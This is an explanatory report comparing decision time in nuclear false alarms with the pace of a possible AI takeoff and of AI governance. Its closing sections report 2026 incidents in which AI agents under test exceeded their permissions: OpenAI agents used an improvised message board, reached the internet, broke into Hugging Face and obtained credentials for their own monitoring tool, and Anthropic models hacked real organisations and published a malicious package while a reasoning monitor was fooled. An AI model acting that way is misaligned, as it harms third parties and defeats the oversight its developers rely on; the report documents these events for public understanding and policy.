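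One of the four alarms came at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. A West Coast radar indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call. In a memorandum written that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing, so the duty officer did not escalate the alarm. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom noted that staff could have connected the president at once, but that the data were too uncertain for any confident decision.

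The better-known alarm followed on 9 November. Screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Harold Brown, the Defense Secretary, explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum filed with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within about a minute, officers at several command posts noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. They judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

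By then, some forces had already responded to the alarm. Forden reports in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that at least ten fighters took off, and that the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Forden also reports that missile launch crews received a preliminary warning. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Both statements can be true if the crews were warned but not ordered to change their readiness.

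The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the false alarm occurred while NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation somehow passed into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. Most accounts incorrectly say that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake.

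The Archive also connects this alarm with a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later Defense Secretary. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski learned in a third call, a minute before he meant to phone Carter, that other warning systems showed nothing. The story doesn't fit the November alarm well, because Forden puts that alarm shortly before 9 a.m. and six minutes is very little time for three calls. The story may be about a different alarm, or it may have been exaggerated in retelling.

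Seven months later, a faulty 46-cent computer chip put random numbers of missiles on the screens. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers soon grew suspicious because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. The November display had been harder to dismiss on sight because it showed a coherent attack.

### Petrov and the Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations were already tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker that received the satellite data. According to RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command.

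Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He had often heard that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. He also distrusted the new satellites. According to a press account quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), he decided within five minutes, partly on a guess. Ground radars could have detected real missiles only some minutes later. They showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today notes. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile flames.

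Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and Forden suggests that Soviet commanders might have been unwilling to start a war on the evidence of one untried system, so Petrov may not deserve the credit he often gets for preventing a nuclear war. He doubted the alarm mainly because it showed only five missiles. This is worrying because, if the same reflection had registered as several hundred, his training would have led him to believe it.

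### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. In flight, it looked to Russian radar operators like a US submarine-launched missile that could explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews.

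President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football", the device that links a Russian president to military advisers, for the first time. The rocket flew away from Russia, and the alarm probably lasted less than ten minutes. Russian satellites were watching the US missile fields around the clock, so Forden infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown no mass attack. This is hard to reconcile with Forden's statement that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch everything it had. Still, the warning reached a head of state who could order a launch, which no American false alarm is known to have done.

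A second source of evidence settled most of these alarms. US rules now require officers to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, before treating it as real. But radars detect a long-range missile several minutes after satellites do, so the check works only if there is time to wait for the radar.

Chambers and colleagues are reassured that US staff identified every past false warning before a president had to decide whether to launch. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, is less reassured because officials might have reacted more strongly in 1979 or 1980 if the alarm had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The record cannot settle this because it contains few serious alarms and none during a war between nuclear powers, when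 an enemy might already have damaged the sensors.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

Leaders had far more time in the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days while a small group of advisers argued over the response. At first Kennedy and most of the group leaned towards bombing the sites. By the time he spoke to the public on 22 October, he had chosen a naval blockade. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove US missiles from Turkey.

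Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took part in the discussions. In his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), he judged that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a quite different course, "filled with far greater risks". His account may be self-serving, but recordings of the first day's meetings confirm that an air strike was popular. Washington also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons. An air strike might have led to an invasion, and the invading force could have faced those weapons. The extra days gave the group time to settle on an option that was less dangerous if such weapons were present, even though it did not learn of them in that time.

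The days after the announcement were also dangerous. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and US warships harassed a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy's argument therefore supports taking time to think before committing forces, but it is a much weaker case for a long confrontation with those forces on alert. Later writers on AI have used the crisis in a thought experiment in which the same events happen many times faster.

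A government can reverse most outbreak measures but not a missile launch, so speed helps in a nuclear crisis mainly in detection. Each minute saved in spotting a missile gives leaders another minute to judge the report. After that, nuclear safety mostly depends on giving them longer before they must act irreversibly.

### Measures that buy time or clarity

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control. After it failed, governments turned to more modest measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, a message between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take half a day to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, which they moved to satellites under a 1971 agreement. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a further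 protocol, in effect from 1977, that seems to have stayed secret until 2013.

A quick message helps only if the recipient believes it. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that parts of the complaint were "inaccurate and unacceptable". Forden discusses a later plan for a joint US-Russian warning centre in Moscow and argues that Russia would never trust the United States to pass on evidence of a US attack, so Russian leaders need reliable warning systems of their own.

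Launch notifications address a narrower problem, the risk that a harmless launch will be mistaken for an attack. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range ballistic missiles. The agreement did not cover the Norwegian rocket launched in 1995, and that episode showed that a notice is useless if the ministry that receives it does not pass it on to radar operators.

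Survivable forces do more to reduce the pressure, because a president who is sure of being able to retaliate later can wait. Survivable command posts and communications have the same effect, and Chambers and colleagues recommend giving priority to protecting both. They also recommend regular exercises, because they found that most of the senior people a president would consult have had very little exposure to the procedure. If a secretary of state has to learn the vocabulary during the call, less of the seven minutes is left for the decision.

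A more drastic measure is de-alerting, which means physically changing missiles so that nobody can launch them for hours or days. A president would then have to wait for better information before firing. The US government's 2010 nuclear policy review rejected the idea for land-based missiles. In a crisis, both sides might rush to restore their missiles to readiness, and each would have a reason to strike before the other had finished.

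### The case for keeping prompt launch

People inside government have disagreed about launch on warning for decades. The National Security Archive (2019) records that the physicist Richard Garwin, a government science adviser, saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior official under Ronald Reagan, attacked it in the *Washington Post*.

Chambers and colleagues give the fullest case for keeping the option to launch before incoming warheads arrive. They argue that if Russia could count on destroying US missiles in their silos, it might hope to leave the United States with a small force and no choice but to give in. Russia cannot count on this if the silos may be empty when its warheads arrive. It would also have to consider that a president with minutes to choose might order a very large response. In their view, giving up the option would weaken deterrence in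 order to reduce an already low risk of launching by mistake. They think the more serious risk is that leaders short of time in a real war misread the enemy's intentions and order a strike that makes things worse.

The case for prompt launch depends largely on whether submarines can be found. While they remain hard to find, an attacker faces devastating retaliation even if it destroys the silos, so prompt launch adds little to deterrence and a president loses little by waiting. If new sensors made submarines easy to track, prompt launch would deter more, but a president would also face more pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. On present evidence submarines are still hard to find, since Chambers and colleagues themselves find no credible threat to those on patrol. That favours planning to ride out an attack. It does not settle whether to de-alert the missiles, because there would still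 be a danger of states racing to put them back on alert.

### Where things stand in 2026

The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, though US bombers are no longer on daily alert. China has built hundreds of new silos since about 2020, and the US Defense Department believes China is also moving towards launch on warning. That would give a third large nuclear power the same problem of false alarms.

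The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Defense Department is replacing many parts of the American nuclear command network, which has some 250 systems. Cortino and Murphy date the last significant upgrade to the 1980s and warn that the newer, internet-like networks may not have been shown to work under attack. Better sensors should give earlier and clearer warning, but changing systems introduces new faults, and the false alarm of November 1979 began with a computer test.

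The Nautilus Institute (2026) analysed a Strategic Command instruction released under freedom of information law. It found that, for attacks within a region, the doctrine accepts possible false warnings to allow more time to alert people. This is sensible when the response is to take shelter, but it would be a bad choice if the same signal prompted a nuclear launch.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, so inspections had stopped well before the treaty expired. Without the cap, either country can put more warheads on each missile. Doing this with missiles in silos would make them more tempting targets, undoing one of the changes that eased the pressure to launch early. The hotline and the 1988 notification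 agreement did not lapse with the treaty.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026 a senior US defence official told the *Washington Post* that a human would stay "in the loop" on every such decision and that no policy to hand it to AI was under consideration, according to a statement reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. Neither promise includes a way to verify it.

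Both promises concern the final decision, but AI could influence that decision much earlier, for instance by sorting sensor data or drafting the options a president sees. Cortino and Murphy also list AI-enabled deception among the threats the command system must withstand. Faster analysis might give a president a few more minutes. But if a single AI system merged all the data into one assessment, a president with seven minutes might have nothing independent to check it against. Officers caught the error of November 1979 because they could compare NORAD's display with data straight from the sensors.

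A human in the loop can have very little to decide. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's political and military leaders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with those leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to missiles across the country. Perimeter may have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait out a doubtful warning, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival. But it also left the final decision to officers who would have had almost no way to find out what had happened above ground.

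## How much could an AI takeoff shorten the time for decisions?

Informed estimates of how long an AI takeoff would leave for decisions range from months to decades, whereas nuclear planners know roughly how long a missile takes to arrive. Researchers disagree about how fast AI will improve and how soon better AI would change anything outside the companies that build it.

### A century of progress in a decade

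MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They compare human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year, with AI research effort, which was growing about 25-fold a year on the trends of early 2025. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would make an equal contribution.

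| What grows | Growth per year (2025 estimates) |
|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4.5-fold |
| Training efficiency, from better algorithms | 3-fold |
| Gains from work after the main training, such as tool use | 3-fold |
| Efficiency of running a model at a given level of ability | 10-fold |
| Computing power available for running models | 2.5-fold |
| Human research effort | 4 per cent |

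The 25-fold figure is the tenfold gain in running efficiency multiplied by the 2.5-fold growth in computing power for running models. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as more than 500 times faster than human growth, which is true if we compare percentage growth rates (2,400% against 4%). If we compare doubling times, the gap is closer to 80 times, because AI research effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years.

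While AI does little of the world's research, growth in its research effort barely changes the total. But if that effort were 1 per cent of the human level, it would reach about a quarter of the human level a year later and about six times the human level the year after.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort because the easiest discoveries come first and people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development, AI research effort still grows ten million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. They think it will probably match human effort within two decades.

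They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. That allowance is a guess, and extra thinking cannot make patients in a drug trial age faster. They reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance enough to make up for slower ones. That would preserve the average rate of progress but make the argument less relevant to decisions, because a century's progress in pure mathematics would give a cabinet far less to decide than a century's progress in weapons.

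Newer estimates of several trends are higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, or about sixfold a year. They also report that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. The 4.5-fold growth in training computing power is still a 2025 figure, and it is uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold for 2022 to 2024.

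### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up while human thought, elections and treaty talks do not. If everything in society sped up tenfold together, by contrast, the same events would happen sooner.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the pace by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the crisis, has less than an hour to persuade the submarine's captain.

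The Cuban example speeds up diplomacy along with technology. The real crisis took 13 days largely because ships had to sail, messages had to cross the world and advisers had to argue, and faster research would have shortened little of that. MacAskill and Moorhouse's second example fits their argument better. In it, the century's inventions arrive on their actual dates, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. A crisis need not be shorter, but people have far less time to understand each invention before the next arrives.

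If technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, a four-year term of office would span forty years' worth of technical change. The American legal provisions that took between 435 and 664 days to enact would have spanned 12 to 18 years' worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the FDA's notice period for its 2020 vaccine meeting as an example of a rigid schedule. They accept that AI advisers could improve and speed up decisions, though officials would still have to understand the advice and agree on it.

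Acceleration can also favour dangers over defences. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. In computer security, software could carry out both attack and defence quickly, so defenders might keep up.

### The software feedback loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario does not depend on AI accelerating its own progress. An intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research rapidly raises AI capability, would leave much less time for decisions. It would happen fastest through software improvements, because a company can almost immediately start using a better model to develop the next one, while new chips take years to design and manufacture.

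Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than current systems, those computers could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands.

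Whether this workforce would keep accelerating progress depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose the first AI researchers double the performance of their successors, but those successors manage only a 1.5-fold gain and the next generation less still. The result is a burst of progress that fades. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

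growth of software quality per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, E is research effort, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much progress rises with more researchers. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A then varies with A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

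Chan and colleagues take central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. Averaging across them gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. Developers would then need only about five weeks to make the gains that now take them a year.

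A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is odd if they duplicate one another's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same *r* stretches the 17 months to about 23, so the result still holds, though it would not with a lower *r*. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for *r* extends below 1, where progress slows. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and may account for some of the gains attributed to software, but they leave out most gains made after the main training. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

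### What could slow the loop

Even with high returns to research effort, a shortage of computing power could stop the loop. Researchers need it to test their ideas in experiments, and the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if those experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments must grow that much. Researchers can already use small experiments to partly predict how large models will behave, but these may miss techniques that work only at scale.

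Tasks that AI cannot do also limit the speedup. If people must do a tenth of the work at their present speed, and the steps follow one another, the whole process becomes only ten times faster even if AI does the rest instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this kind of constraint in a growth model by treating research tasks as complements, so that doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing less of another. The model separates gains that let the same computers do more AI research from gains that shrink the share of tasks only humans can do. Gains of the first kind help less and less while that human share remains. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it cannot show that an intelligence explosion would overcome them.

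A takeoff's speed also depends on the time needed to build each new system, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Many models of takeoff treat improvement as continuous, and some of their curves reach infinity at a finite date. Ord proves that growth cannot do this unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the gain in each generation. He thinks the generation time would more likely reach a minimum. Growth would first speed up as AI took over from people, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally level off.

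Chan and colleagues calculate that the last doubling before progress reaches ten times its present pace would take about two weeks. The largest training runs can now take three months or more. To keep to that timetable, each run would have to deliver several doublings, or developers would have to improve models without retraining them from scratch. Long runs would give officials natural points to review what a company had built, but each new system could differ more from the last.

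### AI doing AI research in 2026

AI systems already do much of the routine work of AI development. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent.

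OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. These figures measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

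An outside assessment comes closer to measuring the pace itself. In November, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It cited a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. More staff and computing power can also raise the pace, so the doubling does not measure the feedback loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings.

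Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Several of them work at OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have unusual knowledge of the subject and also a stake in it.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the speed of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on the second stage, when models learn to solve science problems and write code. The choice of scale can also change the apparent trend. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

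### The view that adoption sets the pace

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the main opposing account. In the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. A better model has little effect on a hospital until someone builds a usable product around it, staff learn to use it, and managers and regulators change the procedures that block its use.

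*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives evidence that people and institutions are slow to adopt new technology. Hardly any ChatGPT users had tried the slower "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the problems this delay causes. The guide's forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling, so a new model's performance is not evidence for or against it.

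Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has more time than the takeoff models imply. If benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, companies, professions and governments have many chances to shape the outcome after a capability appears. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would produce superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans across most cognitive work), because many obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the software. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

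Their position on self-improvement has since changed. The 2025 guide says the field is nowhere close to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make measuring progress towards it the first item on their research agenda. They chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously people take the obstacles to its effects. They think many AI executives take only the power seriously, while defenders of existing institutions take only the obstacles seriously. They want more work that takes both seriously. For instance, if AI finds promising drugs quickly but trials still take years, they would ask how to make testing faster and more efficient.

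They also think AI's success on tasks with checkable answers gives a misleading picture of its ability to do research. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, but note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Both results are consistent with AI systems being able to complete research projects but not reliably produce publishable work. This weakness may not last, and the team that ran the first test recognises this and plans to repeat it with newer models.

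### How much time each view implies

Some of these disputes are about what AI will be able to do, and others are about how quickly its abilities will spread. The two kinds have different implications for how much time is available to make decisions.

| Question | Concerns | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do returns to research effort stay above 1 after full automation? | Capability | Major advances could come weeks or months apart | Progress slows after an initial burst |
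| Must experiments grow with the largest training runs? | Capability | The supply of computing power limits the pace | Software could keep accelerating for longer |
| Does AI need wide use in the real world to keep improving? | Both | Slow adoption also delays new abilities | One company could get far ahead before the public saw much |
| Must organisations change before AI has large effects? | Spread | Society has years or decades to adapt | Effects follow soon after new abilities |

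The question about real-world use could reconcile the two accounts. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asks what would follow if developers could not build AGI (AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work) in isolation from the real world. In that case, hospitals and factories that were slow to adopt AI would also slow its development. This idea is weakest for programming, because AI agents can test code and see the results within the AI company.

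Slow adoption gives more time for some problems than for others. Jobs and medical care change only as thousands of organisations adopt AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable is plausible there even if AI improves very fast. But AI companies adopt their own tools at once, and one group of people or one badly controlled system may be enough to cause harm. In 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had released those agents to the public or built a product around them.

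The time for decisions also depends on who knows what is happening. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their most advanced research systems internally first, so substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. If progress took 17 months to reach ten times its present pace, and a government learned of the acceleration only after a year, it would have five months to decide and act before that point.

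## How quickly have governments and companies responded to AI risks?

Most governments have taken more than five months to pass a law on AI. Companies can move faster once they notice a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped a whole class of tests on the day it found signs that its models had reached the internet during them. But the earliest break-in it found that week had happened in April.

### Laws and treaties

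The European Union's AI Act is the most far-reaching AI law so far. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and member governments gave final approval on 21 May 2024, three years and one month later. The Act came into force that August, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, followed by duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Under the law as passed, the main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, would begin in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

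In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. On those dates, the Act would take between six and a half and just over seven years to go from proposal to full application.

The Commission's 2021 timetable had the Act coming into force in the second half of 2022 and applying from the second half of 2024 at the earliest. It came into force about two years late. One advantage of the delay was that legislators had time to add rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft did not specifically cover. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a law finished on schedule would have done little to regulate the systems that soon dominated the debate. The added rules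 did not apply until 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, moved faster with its convention on AI and human rights. Governments negotiated it in about two years, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. They made agreement easier by leaving out national security and letting each country choose how to apply the rules to private companies. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members.

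Talks on autonomous weapons have taken far longer. In November 2013, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026, thirteen years later, they agreed to start developing rules. Experts now have two years to draw up a text. According to the Science Diplomat's report on the meeting, governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding.

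| Measure | Formal start | Text agreed | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026 as passed; December 2027 or August 2028 under the proposed delay |
| Council of Europe convention | 2022 | May 2024 | After five ratifications |
| Autonomous weapons rules | November 2013 | Draft due in 2028 | Not settled |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |

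California's law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It began to apply just under a year after it was introduced, so a legislature can act within a year when a law is narrow and has enough votes. Just under a year is still more than twice the five months in the example of a government that learns of an AI takeoff late.

### The break-ins of 2026

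Response times in the incidents of 2026 can be measured more closely, because the companies involved have published dates for several stages of their response. The best documented incident is the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that well before the break-in, an internal OpenAI team saw agents passing information through an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, about a month after the team saw the message board, a monitoring tool raised an alert about it, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

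| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Monitoring alert at OpenAI; the test continues | −24 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown AI system | −5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI's agents find a flaw that leads them into OpenAI's own systems | −2 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 0 |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins a review and stops its cybersecurity tests | 2 |
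| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three break-ins by its own models | 3 |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes them | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report | 36 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 70 |
| 31 December | Internal safety teams and outside auditors due | 163 |

OpenAI's failure in June came at the decision stage, as it did in many governments in February 2020. A tool raised the alarm and people looked at it, but the test continued. OpenAI accepted in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The qualification about hindsight is fair, because a company that stopped a test after every alert would finish few tests. Still, the on-call staff could have stopped this one and resumed it later with little loss, and the agents went on to run their own code on 41 of Hugging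 Face's servers.

The second break-in, into OpenAI's own network, shows how a late response can become harder to carry out. The agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. An attacker with such credentials might be able to interfere with the alarms. Hugging Face had already published its account by then, on 16 July, as summarised in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose it was, so no one at OpenAI would have known from the account alone to switch something off.

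By contrast, nobody had noticed Anthropic's three incidents before the company began reviewing its test runs, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs. In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for hidden information that they had to retrieve for the exercise.

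Judged by the 7-1-7 target that health ministries use, Anthropic was very late in detecting the incidents and fairly prompt afterwards. The earliest of the three took place in April, about three months before anyone recognised it. On 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, the company told its testing partner and began notifying the affected organisations. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic would have missed the target for both detection and notification, though no authority has set an equivalent for AI.

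These delays are long compared with the incidents themselves. In each run, the model was active for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic, which built the model, took much longer to learn of it. An automatic block can prevent damage that happens this quickly, but a person reviewing transcripts weeks later cannot. Anthropic later found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. A different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

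Anthropic's disclosure was fast but incomplete. To publish quickly, the company used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. Staff found these runs, along with a fourth break-in, in August while gathering material for METR, the non-profit evaluator. The break-in dated from January, so it had gone undetected for about seven months. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported it on 10 September. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts then found no further cases as severe.

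The first explanation did not hold up either. On 30 July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly acted on a false belief about where they were. By September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it judged that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards the conclusion that suited the task. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence became unambiguous. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. Publishing early was probably still right, since other companies could check their own tests while the analysis continued. But a regulator who had written a rule in August based on the first explanation might have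 addressed only internet connections.

### What the White House Accord requires

President Donald Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) That was 61 days after Anthropic's first disclosure, 70 after OpenAI's and 75 after Hugging Face's. These counts leave out the time the companies took to notice what had happened. The signing came about eight months after the January break-in.

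Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the accord's four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

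The accord appears to be at least partly a response to the incidents. Under the first layer, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which is what had happened over the summer. The second layer fits OpenAI's case well, because a team responsible for following up problems might have questioned the decision of 27 June. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to the series of safety failures.

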